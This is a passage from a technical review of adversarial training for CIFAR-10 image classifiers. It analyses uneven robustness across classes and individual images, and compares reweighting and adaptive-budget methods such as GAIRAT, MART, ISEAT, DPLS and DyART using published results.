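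Robust overfitting has competing explanations. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* mentions earlier accounts based on the losses of individual images and on wrong labels, and proposes one based on features that classes share. It also shows that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is more severe at a budget of 8/255 than at 2/255. In Ding and colleagues' ℓ2 experiments, the relative spread of test margins grew with the budget too, so a larger budget could produce both effects without either causing the other.

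## Differences in robustness between classes

Many studies of uneven robustness compare whole classes, such as cats and cars, instead of single images. A class's average robustness is easy to measure because CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class and a fixed-budget attack is enough. But the average doesn't show how robustness varies between images in the same class.

### What a class average can hide

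The law of total variance splits the spread of any robustness score s into two parts. For classes of equal size,

variance of s = variance of the class means + average variance within classes.

In the following invented example, with margins in units of 1/255, the first part is zero.

| Class | Margins | Mean | Variance | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2, 2, 14, 14 | 8 | 36 | 50% |
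| Cars | 7, 7, 9, 9 | 8 | 1 | 50% |

Both averages are the same for the two classes, but half the cats are very fragile. The total variance is 18.5, all of it within the classes.

A difference between class means proves that robustness is uneven across images. If two classes of equal size have mean robustness of 4 and 12, the standard deviation over all images must be at least 4, however robustness varies within each class. Robustness can also vary between individual images when the class means are equal.

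The same formula applies to robust accuracy if each image scores 1 for withstanding the attack and 0 for failing. The variance within a class with robust accuracy q is then q(1 − q).

### Class gaps on CIFAR-10

In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained one PreAct ResNet-18 with standard training and another with PGD adversarial training. They attacked both with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table gives their error rates as accuracies. Its last column is each class's clean error after adversarial training divided by its clean error after standard training.

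| Class | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Robust accuracy, adversarial | Growth in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 3.4 times |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 1.8 times |
| Truck | 95.7% | 90.5% | 57.7% | 2.2 times |
| Plane | 96.0% | 88.3% | 55.1% | 2.9 times |
| Horse | 94.8% | 90.2% | 53.0% | 1.9 times |
| Frog | 94.9% | 87.4% | 48.5% | 2.5 times |
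| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 2.7 times |
| Bird | 93.6% | 76.7% | 31.6% | 3.6 times |
| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 25.3% | 3.4 times |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 3.1 times |

The standard network had a robust accuracy of 0% in every class.

Robust accuracy is 48 percentage points higher for cars than for cats. About 29 of those points come from cats that the network misclassifies without any attack, and about 20 come from cats that it classifies correctly but that lie too close to the decision boundary to withstand the attack. Among correctly classified images, 70% of cars withstand the attack, compared with 27% of cats.

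These large gaps between classes account for only about 10% of the variation between images in the pass-or-fail score. The variance of the ten robust accuracies is 0.024, and the total variance of the score is 0.247. Class may account for a quite different share of the variance in margins, because the cars' margins of 7 and 9 in the invented example count as opposite results in the pass-or-fail score.

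Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found a similar pattern with a smaller network, ResNet-56. After standard training, clean accuracy averaged 92.9%, and the worst class was about 9 points lower. After adversarial training, clean accuracy averaged 78.9%, and the worst class was about 30 points lower. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack averaged 48.8%, and the worst class was more than 30 points lower.

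### Are the gaps only magnified?

One objection is that adversarial training enlarges existing class gaps rather than creating them. Benz and colleagues provide evidence that the gaps already exist. They found them in standard networks on every dataset they tried, and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the same classes tended to do badly after both standard and adversarial training.

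The figures from Xu and colleagues agree. Across the ten classes, clean error after standard training has a correlation of 0.95 with clean error after adversarial training. Adversarial training multiplies the mean error by 2.8 and the standard deviation between classes by 3.3, so the coefficient of variation rises only from 0.48 to 0.57. Accuracy falls by 23.5 percentage points on cats and 4.3 on cars, but the error on cars grows by a slightly larger factor.

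Adversarial training does more than magnify existing differences in error between classes. Horses and deer have almost the same error after standard training, 5.2% and 6.1%, but 9.8% and 20.8% after adversarial training. A uniform increase in error across classes can't produce that gap.

A test at 8/255 can't show whether adversarial training makes robustness more uneven across classes, because the standard network fails on every image and so has no class gap. If standard training gave cats a mean margin of 0.3/255 and cars 0.9/255, multiplying every margin by 15 would raise the means to 4.5/255 and 13.5/255. Most cars would then pass the test and most cats would fail, although the mean margin for cars would still be three times that for cats. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) makes a related point with a toy dataset in which three classes have similar accuracy but one lies much closer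 to the decision boundary. A fair comparison would measure class margins in both networks, or test the standard one with much smaller perturbations.

Xu and colleagues also asked whether the wider gaps in clean accuracy are just a by-product of lower overall accuracy, using a model in which average accuracy barely changes. The model has two equally common classes that follow bell curves, and the class with the wider curve is harder to classify. The best linear classifier adds up the coordinates of an input and compares the sum with a threshold. Adversarial training moves this threshold towards the wider class, which raises that class's clean error and lowers the other's.

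In one illustration, the classes are centred on (2, 2) and (−2, −2), with variances of 2 and 1 in each coordinate, and the training budget is 0.5 in ℓ∞.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, wide class | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Clean error, compact class | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Mean signed margin, wide class | 2.28 | 2.18 |
| Mean signed margin, compact class | 1.72 | 1.82 |

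The gap in error between the classes roughly triples, while the average error stays near 1%. But the margins become slightly more even. The wide class starts with the larger mean margin, and its errors come from its long tail. Moving the threshold brings the two mean margins closer without changing the spread within each class, so the coefficient of variation over all inputs falls from about 0.46 to 0.44.

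### Larger training budgets

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) found that the variance in robust accuracy between classes grew with the perturbation budget used in training. The next table gives robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under a one-step attack of size 16/255.

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes |
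|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Under the one-step attack at 16/255, cats and deer lose robustness while horses and ships gain it. This is not strong evidence of a heavier lower tail, because the attack is weak. The network trained at 4/255 has an average robust accuracy of 28.9% under this attack, but only 3.3% under 20-step PGD of the same size. Most images that survived the one-step attack were therefore not robust at 16/255, so the apparent decline for cats may be poor evidence about their margins.

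The trend in relative spread, the standard deviation between classes divided by the average robust accuracy, also depends on the attack. As the training budget grows from 4/255 to 16/255, relative spread rises from 0.39 to 0.48 under the one-step attack. Under PGD it falls from 0.79 to 0.52, although the standard deviation rises from about 2.6 to 12.4 points.

Ma and colleagues also proved that, for linear classifiers on two normally distributed classes, the variance between classes grows with the training budget. Part of their argument assumes that both classes have the same spread, which makes the problem symmetric unless one class is more common. That part can't explain gaps on CIFAR-10, where all classes have the same number of images.

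Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) give better evidence in *CFA* that large perturbation budgets can hurt hard classes. They trained eight CIFAR-10 networks with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and tested them all with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Between epochs 101 and 120, when average robustness peaked, the easy classes gained from every increase in the budget, but the hard classes, chiefly birds, cats and deer, became less robust once the budget passed 8/255. Between epochs 181 and 200, larger budgets helped every class, which Wei and colleagues attribute to weaker robust overfitting.

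The measured gap also depends on the choice of epoch. In one run, robust accuracy at epoch 108 was 53.2% on average and 23.5% for the worst class. Two epochs later, the figures were 52.6% and 28.1%. Near the peak, worst-class accuracy often moved by almost 10 points between neighbouring epochs, while the average moved by less than 1. A difference of a few points in worst-class accuracy between two training methods may therefore come only from the choice of checkpoint.

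Wei and colleagues use a model to explain why robust accuracy is lower in hard classes. In the model, each image has one robust feature, which indicates the wrong label more often in the hard class than in the easy one. Suppose the feature indicates the correct label for 90% of images in the easy class and 70% in the hard class. A classifier that relies almost entirely on this feature then has robust accuracies close to 90% and 70%. Both classes contain robust and non-robust images and differ only in the proportions. In this example, class accounts for about 6% of the variance in whether an image is robust.

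### Similar classes

In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) attribute a class's low robustness to its similarity to the other classes in the task. They trained one robust classifier on cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on cats and four kinds of vehicle. The cat images were the same, but cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first task and the highest in the second. In two-class tasks, birds were hardest to separate from deer, easier to separate from horses and easiest to separate from trucks. The accuracy gap between the two classes was also largest with deer, smaller with horses and smallest with trucks.

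This makes sense because an image's margin depends only on the nearest other label, so one similar class can make the margin small. The fragility of a cat photograph therefore depends on which other classes the model has to tell apart from cats. The photograph may contain plenty of robust evidence that the animal is not a truck but very little that it is not a dog.

The account may also explain why adversarial training would magnify class gaps. In the two-class model of Lee and colleagues (2024), both the error of the hard class and the gap between the classes grow as the centres move closer together. Both depend on half the distance between the centres in standard training, and on that half-distance minus ε in adversarial training. With ε = 1, a pair of classes with a half-distance of 10 loses a tenth of its separation, while a closer pair with a half-distance of 2 loses half.

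The researchers compared this explanation with the one based on wide classes. Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, robust accuracy correlated with a class's average distance from the others, but not with the variance within the class. Ten classes is a small sample, and the distances come from an adversarially trained network, so they may partly reflect that network's weaknesses. The experiments that change which other classes a class is grouped with are more convincing.

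### Class-specific weights and budgets

Class-level remedies adjust either a class's weight in the training loss or how strongly the training attack perturbs its images. Xu and colleagues tried both in Fair Robust Learning. The method measures each class's errors on held-out images and gives classes that lag too far behind more weight, a larger perturbation budget, or both. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a target gap of 5 points.

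| Training | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 84.5% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| Class weights | 84.0% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Class budgets | 83.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| Both | 83.0% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

The combined method improves both average and worst-class robust accuracy. However, its training perturbations can be as large as 16/255, while the test uses 8/255, so some of the gain in the average may come from stronger training. With a larger network, WRN-28, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 21.2% to 32.9%, but the average fell from 47.8% to 46.8%.

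Changing class weights alone can substantially reduce average robust accuracy. Benz and colleagues raised a class's weight after every epoch in which its accuracy was below average and lowered it otherwise. Robust accuracy for cats rose by about 7 points, but the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. The other nine classes must therefore have lost about 10 points each on average, so much of the new equality came from making strong classes weaker.

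Wei and colleagues' method, CFA, chooses a budget and a regularisation strength for each class during training. It also averages the network's weights over epochs in a way meant to keep robustness on the worst class stable. They report that CFA beats earlier methods on overall robustness and fairness between classes.

DAFA shifts weight and budget to a hard class from the classes similar to it, measuring similarity by the average probability the network gives to each wrong class. For cats, this takes more from the other animals than from the vehicles. In a test with birds and cats, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that whichever class they trained with a larger budget did better on both clean and attacked images. They report that, on several datasets, the full method significantly improved the worst class while keeping average robust accuracy about the same.

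More recently, CODAT, the method in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), considerably improved robust accuracy for cats and deer on CIFAR-10 but still slightly lowered it for some of the best classes, compared with plain adversarial training. It had the lowest variance between classes of all the methods tested, under three different attacks.

None of these results shows that robustness became more equal across individual images. If all ten classes in the network of Xu and colleagues had the average robust accuracy of 44.7%, there would be no variance between classes, but the total variance in whether images pass or fail would still be 0.247, because it depends only on the average. All of that variance would be between images of the same class, and a class-wide budget treats those images alike, whether they are fragile or robust.

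## Experiments that change how each example is trained

If adversarial training loses average robustness because some images gain less than others, changing the training to help those images should raise the average. Researchers have tested this by changing the perturbation budget, loss weight or label of individual images instead of whole classes. These experiments can give better evidence about cause than the tracking studies, provided the change affects unevenness and little else.

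### Penalising the most vulnerable images

In 2025 Li and Spratling took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and trained it for ten more epochs with an extra penalty. In each batch they picked the 10% of images with the highest adversarial vulnerability and added

η ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

to the loss of each one. Here f(x) is the list of logits, so the penalty grows with the change that the attack δ causes in the network's output. They repeated the experiment with η from 0 to 4. As η grew, the standard deviation of vulnerability fell on the training images and robust accuracy rose on the test images, while accuracy on unmodified images declined.

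| | Plain adversarial training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (fifty-step PGD) | 51.78% | 55.95% |
| Standard deviation of vulnerability | 0.467 | 0.196 |
| Mean of the most vulnerable 10% | 1.527 | 0.633 |
| Share with vulnerability of 1 or more | 12.38% | 0.14% |
| Share with vulnerability of 0 or less | 12.14% | 12.00% |

Li and Spratling count this as evidence for their account of robust overfitting, but the penalty affected more than the spread of vulnerability. If every vulnerability in the plain network were multiplied by 0.42, the standard deviation would be 0.196, the mean for the most vulnerable 10% would be 0.641, and the share at or below zero would not change. All three figures are very close to the measured ones. Although the penalty applied to only a tenth of each batch, its effect looks much like reducing every image's vulnerability by the same proportion,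 so the relative spread may hardly have changed.

Vulnerability can also fall without any change in margins, because it depends on the scale of the logits. Halving every logit cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the penalty pushes training toward smaller logits. If PGD worked equally well on both networks, the four-point rise in robust accuracy shows that some margins grew past the budget.

Li and Spratling ran a sharper test, comparing the targeted penalty with the same kind of penalty on every image. They used a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, and a version of the penalty that also perturbs the network's weights. They fine-tuned the same starting network for 40 epochs each time and measured robustness with AutoAttack.

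| Images that receive the penalty | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain adversarial training) | 85.90% | 53.42% |
| All, equally | 85.15% | 56.20% |
| The most vulnerable 10% of each batch | 85.53% | 56.36% |
| All, weighted by vulnerability rank | 85.63% | 56.46% |

The equal penalty achieves 2.78 of the 3.04 points gained by the best version. Targeting adds only 0.26 points, not much more than the standard deviations between runs (0.19 and 0.14). Perturbing the weights without penalizing the logits gives 55.26%, which is more than half of the total gain.

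Targeting may still be efficient. If all versions used the same penalty strength, the 10% version did at least as well as the equal one while penalising a tenth as many images. But most of the improvement in robustness does not depend on treating fragile images differently from the rest.

### Fitting the attack to each image

One group of methods gives robust images larger perturbations during training and fragile images smaller ones. The reasoning is that a fixed perturbation budget is too small for robust images and too large for fragile ones.

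MMA, which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses each image's margin as its budget. It stores a distance for every training image and processes a batch as follows.

1. Separate the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones.
2. Attack each correctly classified image with PGD at its stored distance.
3. Search along the direction of that perturbation for the point where the prediction changes, and store the new distance.
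4. If this distance is below a maximum, d_max, train on the perturbed image at the boundary, with a weight of two thirds. The unmodified image gets the other third.
5. Train on misclassified images without any perturbation.

Ding and colleagues proved that, with a suitable step size, lowering the correct class's deficit at the nearest boundary point increases the margin. As the boundary moves away from an image, the stored distance grows, and the method uses a larger perturbation on that image the next time. The adversarial part of the loss excludes images whose distance to the boundary exceeds d_max. The method trains a misclassified image for robustness only after the model classifies it correctly.

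The paper's ℓ2 histograms show fewer images with margins near zero under MMA than under PGD training, but the PGD training used a very large budget. Its ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 allow a comparison at the usual budget of 8/255. The last three rows below are estimates that count misclassified images as having zero margin and assume that margins are spread evenly between the tested distances.

| | PGD training at 8/255 | PGD training at 16/255 | MMA, d_max = 32/255 |
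|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.14% | 68.86% | 84.36% |
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 67.73% | 57.99% | 64.82% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 46.47% | 46.09% | 47.18% |
| Robust accuracy at 16/255 | 12.33% | 22.73% | 18.91% |
| Mean margin (in 1/255) | 8.1 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Standard deviation (in 1/255) | 6.6 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

MMA reaches about the same mean margin as PGD training at 16/255, with less spread and far fewer errors on clean images. But its margins are more uneven than those from PGD training at 8/255. More images fail within 4/255, and the gains come from images that were already fairly robust. MMA therefore avoids the damage that too large a budget does to fragile images, but it doesn't help them more than a moderate budget does.

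A flat loss surface could make these figures less reliable. Ding and colleagues found that training only on boundary points flattened the loss so much that PGD had trouble finding the nearest boundary, so they added the clean images in step 4. They also ran a gradient-free attack on 100 test images, and it found no adversarial examples where PGD had failed.

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) varies the number of attack steps so that images that are easy to attack receive weaker perturbations. Instance-adaptive training instead keeps a separate budget for every image. According to *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), it starts with five epochs of ordinary adversarial training and then gives hard images smaller budgets, which prevents the network from fitting them. The paper presents this as a remedy for overfitting and a way to better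 balance clean and robust accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) sets budgets according to a separate vulnerability score.

Li and Spratling object that images which are hard to attack already receive too much regularization, so stronger attacks on them waste effort. They call the approach "fundamentally defective", citing FAT's low score under AutoAttack. But RWP, a method in their own comparison, similarly applies weight perturbations only to images with a small loss, and it reaches 54.61%, compared with 54.04% for ordinary AWP. The difference is small relative to AWP's standard deviation of 0.40, but the result gives no sign that concentrating on easy images is harmful in itself.

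Moderate-margin training addresses the most robust images. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further than necessary along attack directions. As the budget grows, robust accuracy rises by less and less, while more images end up with excessive directional margins. The boundary then cuts into regions containing natural images of another class. The paper proposes fine-tuning the robust network with guidance from a standard network's decision boundary, which moves the robust boundary back slightly.

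Trimming excessive margins would reduce the spread even if no fragile image became more robust. For example, if four images had margins of 2, 8, 10 and 40, cutting the largest to 20 would lower the coefficient of variation from about 0.98 to 0.65 but leave the weakest image at 2. A lower spread after such training would therefore not show whether the lower tail had improved. Trimming could still help fragile images indirectly if the boundary of one class had moved too close to images of another.

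### Giving fragile images more weight

The opposite policy keeps the same budget for every image but gives fragile images more weight in the loss. Its best-known version is GAIRAT, from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). GAIRAT estimates how close an image is to the decision boundary by counting the PGD steps needed to change the prediction.

1. Attack each image with PGD and record the first step at which the network gets it wrong.
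2. Assign a weight that is largest for images that fail at once and smallest for those that survive every step.
3. Rescale the weights so that their average is 1.
4. Multiply each image's adversarial loss by its weight and update the network.

*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) notes that GAIRAT keeps all weights at 1 early in training, because an untrained network's step counts give little useful information about the final boundary.

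Because of the rescaling in step 3, fragile images gain influence only as robust ones lose it. Four images might have weights of 2.0, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The last image then has a twentieth of the first one's influence, and its margin may shrink until the attack succeeds on it sooner and its weight rises again.

The argument for explicit weights is based on what the GAIRAT paper calls the blocking effect. In standard training, a hard image already influences the network strongly because its loss is high. Adversarial training teaches the network to prevent high-loss perturbations, so the losses may no longer identify the important images well enough.

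MART is less direct. It penalises the difference between the network's output probabilities on the clean and attacked versions of an image, and multiplies this penalty by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. An image with p = 0.30 gets a weight of 0.70, and one with p = 0.95 gets 0.05. The largest weights therefore go to images whose correct class gets a low probability even without an attack, and these are not always the images closest to the boundary.

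ISEAT, Li and Spratling's method, ranks images by vulnerability in four steps.

1. Attack every image in the batch with ten-step PGD.
2. Perturb the network's weights in the direction that raises the average loss on the attacked images.
3. Rank the images by how much their loss has risen as a result of both perturbations.
4. Penalise the change in each image's logits, with a weight that falls in equal steps from 1 for the most vulnerable image to 1/128 for the least vulnerable in a batch of 128.

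Using ranks keeps the total strength of the penalty constant even when vulnerability falls across the whole batch. On CIFAR-10, Li and Spratling apply the penalty only after the first cut in the learning rate, because applying it earlier reduced both accuracy and robustness.

Hand-made rules like these have no strong theoretical basis, according to Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. Their method, DONE, derives the weights from an optimisation problem in which an opponent chooses the most damaging weights but pays a price for departing from equal ones. The solution gives image i, with adversarial loss ℓᵢ, a weight of

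wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / r) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / r).

The number r controls how much more weight training gives to images with higher loss. For three images with losses of 0.5, 1 and 3, setting r = 1 gives weights of about 7%, 11% and 82%, while r = 5 gives 27%, 29% and 44%. As r grows, the weights become more equal and the method approaches plain adversarial training. At r = 0, all the weight goes to the image with the highest loss, which makes training unstable and usually hurts performance on new images.

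Sow and colleagues report a gain of 3.5 percentage points in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD and attribute most of it to vulnerable images. A rule that favours such images should produce this result. However, PGD is a weak basis for the claim, because GAIRAT also looked very good before researchers tested it with stronger attacks. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting* (2021) still described GAIRAT's performance as state of the art.

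### AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10

Li and Spratling (2025) compared methods from both policies on CIFAR-10. All the networks were WideResNet-34-10 classifiers, tested with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Treatment of fragile images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Same as others | 85.90% | 53.42% |
| FAT | Weaker attack | 87.97% | 47.48% |
| GAIRAT | More weight on the adversarial loss | 86.30% | 40.30% |
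| MART | Stronger penalty | 84.17% | 51.10% |
| AWP | Same as others | 85.57% | 54.04% |
| MART with AWP | Stronger penalty | 84.43% | 54.23% |
| ISEAT | Stronger penalty | 86.02% | 56.54% |

Neither policy is consistently better. Methods that emphasise fragile images produce both the highest and the lowest robust accuracy, and FAT, which uses weaker attacks on those images, falls in between.

ISEAT's 3.12-point lead over plain adversarial training overstates the benefit of its example weighting because ISEAT also perturbs the network's weights. Whether MART beats its baseline depends on adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). Without AWP, MART is 2.32 points worse than plain adversarial training, but with AWP it is 0.19 points better than AWP alone. ISEAT leads MART with AWP by 2.31 points, though this gap may partly reflect the methods' different penalties. The comparison of equal and targeted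 penalties better isolates the effect of targeting, which added only about a quarter of a point.

Varying the strength of ISEAT's penalty supports this reading. The weakest setting hardly reduces the standard deviation of vulnerability, but it raises robust accuracy from 53.42% to 55.17%, more than half of the gain at the strongest setting.

Li and Spratling also copied the results of existing methods from the original papers or other published sources, choosing those with the same architecture and similar training settings. Small differences in set-up still affect the scores. AWP scores 54.04% in the main comparison, while weight perturbation on its own reaches 55.26% in their fine-tuning experiment, even though the two treatments are nearly the same.

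*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, from 2023, reports an independent comparison on a slightly smaller network, WRN-28-10. Under AutoAttack, MART scores 52.91% and plain adversarial training 53.20%, so MART's deficit shrinks to 0.3 points. GAIRAT scores 38.16%, even lower than in the other comparison. MMA scores 44.02%, nine points below plain adversarial training, although it was slightly ahead at 8/255 in Ding and colleagues' own tests. The small differences between methods therefore vary from study to study, while GAIRAT scores poorly in both comparisons.

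FAT's lower score is hard to interpret because using weaker attacks on fragile images reduces the average strength of training, much as a smaller fixed budget would. The loss of robustness could come from this overall weakening. FAT's clean accuracy is also two points higher, so a fair test would compare it with a plain network trained at a smaller budget and with the same clean accuracy.

### GAIRAT's low score

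GAIRAT comes closest to simply giving fragile images more weight. With it, robust accuracy at 8/255 falls by 13 points in one comparison and 15 in the other. If neglect of those images were the main obstacle to average robustness, the extra weight should have helped or at least done little harm.

The step count is a crude measure of distance, which may explain part of the failure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as an approximation of an image's distance to the class boundary. With a step size of 2/255, images with margins of 0.5/255 and 1.5/255 can both be misclassified after the first step and receive the same weight. Images with margins of 9/255 and 30/255 can also receive the same weight, because both survive the whole attack at a budget of 8/255. The count also depends on the attack used in training, and Li and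 Spratling point out that GAIRAT can be combined with one-step training only if a separate multi-step attack supplies the counts.

Giving fragile images more weight also fails to improve robustness when fragility is measured more finely. MAIL, the method from *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting*, replaces the step count with a margin calculated from the network's outputs. The 2023 comparison combines it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training with separate terms for clean accuracy and for stability under attack. Adding MAIL's weights lowers TRADES's score from 54.28% to 50.14% at 8/255 and leaves it almost unchanged at 2/255, the smallest distance (77.69% without them, 77.65% with them).

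GAIRAT and ISEAT may score differently because only GAIRAT puts extra weight on fitting the label. It multiplies the loss on the correct label, which pushes the network harder to classify a fragile image correctly under attack. If the image has few robust features, the network can do this only by memorising the label, which does not help on new images. ISEAT's additional penalty does not involve the label, so the network can satisfy it by giving the same uncertain answer to the clean and attacked images. Li and Spratling did not test this explanation, but it fits both scores and the results on hard images below.

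The large drop in score from GAIRAT's reweighting disappears when training includes the 500,000 extra images of RST. GAIRAT then scores 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for RST alone, though MART scores only 56.29%. Extra weight on fragile images may be less harmful when there are enough similar images for the network to learn something general from them. The case against GAIRAT's rule is therefore strongest for training on CIFAR-10 alone.

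### Asking less of hard images

Experiments on hard images test the opposite idea, that average robustness improves when the network is no longer trained to fit them. In 2026 Lee and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Their theory treats hard images as ones that a robust network can only memorise. In the experiments, they measured difficulty by how often the network misclassified the unmodified image during training, so a hard image did not necessarily have a small margin.

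The simplest change is to remove images from the training set. Leaving out the hardest images helps most when they make up about 20% of the set. Leaving out 10,000 easy images instead lowers robust accuracy from 51.80% to 49.71%. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the labels of 5,000 images with random ones. Robust accuracy fell steadily during training when the images were easy but stayed close to normal when they were hard. The correct labels of the hard images therefore contributed little to robustness on the test set.

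The best cut-off varies with the dataset and the perturbation budget, so Lee and colleagues proposed difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), a gradual alternative that keeps every image but makes the target less certain for harder ones.

1. Train normally for 90 epochs and record each image's errors.
2. Rescale the error counts to a difficulty s between 0 for the easiest image and 1 for the hardest.
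3. Set the target probability of the correct class to 1 − (1 − λ)s, and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
4. Continue adversarial training with these targets.

With λ = 0.8 and ten classes, the target probability for the correct class stays at 100% for the easiest image, but drops to 90% for an image of medium difficulty and 80% for the hardest. The hardest image's other 20% is split among the wrong classes, at about 2.2% each. Once the network reaches these probabilities, becoming more confident doesn't lower its loss.

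The next table shows the results for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust accuracy is measured under A³, an adaptive version of AutoAttack. Uniform smoothing applies the same amount of smoothing to every image, equal to the average amount in DPLS.

| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Removing the hardest 10% | 86.44% | 52.56% |
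| Uniform smoothing | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| DPLS | 87.13% | 54.03% |

Uniform smoothing, the control, raises robust accuracy by only 0.19 points, compared with 2.23 for DPLS, so nearly all the improvement depends on which images receive the smoothing. This supports treating images differently more strongly than the ISEAT results do, since an equal penalty achieved most of ISEAT's gain. The pattern also holds at smaller perturbation budgets, where DPLS adds 2.05 points at 4/255 and 1.47 at 2/255, while uniform smoothing changes robust accuracy by less than half a point.

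DPLS helps less when combined with stronger methods. It adds 0.55 points each to AWP and RST, and 0.99 to MART, all in versions based on TRADES. These methods may already limit memorisation of hard images.

Self-adaptive training works similarly. It replaces the fixed labels with targets that adjust to the network's predictions, and it lowers the weight of images that the network has trouble fitting. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the easiest 10% of images had weights close to 1 and the hardest 10% had weights around 0.4. Lee and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 52.94% for this method, about a percentage point above plain adversarial training.

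The measured benefit of these methods can depend heavily on the attack. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, DPLS raises robust accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53% under PGD, but only from 35.20% to 42.01% under A³. Most of the apparent gain comes from images on which PGD fails and a better attack succeeds. A penalty on logits could weaken PGD in a similar way, so part of the four-point gain in Li and Spratling's 10% experiment, which they measured with PGD, may also disappear under a better attack.

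Lee and colleagues report that DPLS prevents the network from overfitting the hard training images and makes it learn the easier ones faster, so it probably widens the gap in robustness between hard and easy training images. Li and Spratling's penalty narrowed the absolute spread of vulnerability on the training set. Both methods raised robustness on test images. This suggests that unevenness on training images does not control average robustness, because the two methods probably changed it in opposite directions. The improvements more likely share another cause, which is that both methods limit how strongly training pushes the network toward labels or outputs that it cannot maintain under attack.

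### Changes in the lower tail

Average robust accuracy at 8/255 cannot show whether any of these methods helps the images with the smallest margins. Ding and colleagues report the share of training images with ℓ2 margins below 0.05, and MMA looked better on this measure than PGD training at a large budget. Li and Spratling report the mean vulnerability, a loss-based score, of the worst 10%. Lee and colleagues judge DPLS by accuracy averaged over all test images.

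DyART, the method proposed in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, aims at small margins directly. After ten epochs of standard training, it adds a cost for every correctly classified image with margin R:

h(R) = exp(−αR) / α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

In DyART, the loss falls as the margin grows, most steeply at small margins, so widening a small margin reduces the total loss more than widening a large one by the same amount. Calculating exact margins during training would take too long, so DyART estimates them using a smoothed decision boundary. This boundary always lies closer to the image than the real one, so each estimate would be a lower bound on the margin if the search found the nearest point on the smoothed boundary.

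The preference for small margins is mild in the CIFAR-10 experiments, which use α = 3 and a cut-off of r₀ = 16/255. The slope of the cost has magnitude exp(−3R), which falls from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at a margin of 16/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The cost therefore gives an image on the boundary only about 20% more emphasis than one near the cut-off. The cut-off itself may have a larger effect, since images beyond it no longer affect this part of the training.

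A single DyART step had the intended effect. On a network with standard training, a plain adversarial step moved the boundary closer to 29.2% of the correctly classified images with margins below 4/255. A DyART step on the same network and batch reduced this share to 15.3%.

AutoAttack results at five budgets show how much of this holds for finished networks. The first three columns of the next table are published accuracies. The last two are estimates for correctly classified images, which assume that margins are spread evenly between the tested budgets.

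| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Median margin (in 1/255) | Share below half the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 53.20% | 10.0 | 22% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 54.28% | 10.9 | 22% |
| MART | 83.37% | 76.58% | 52.91% | 10.5 | 22% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 74.24% | 44.02% | 8.5 | 24% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 76.72% | 38.16% | 7.2 | 23% |
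| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96% | 77.65% | 50.14% | 9.8 | 23% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 79.21% | 54.69% | 10.5 | 22% |

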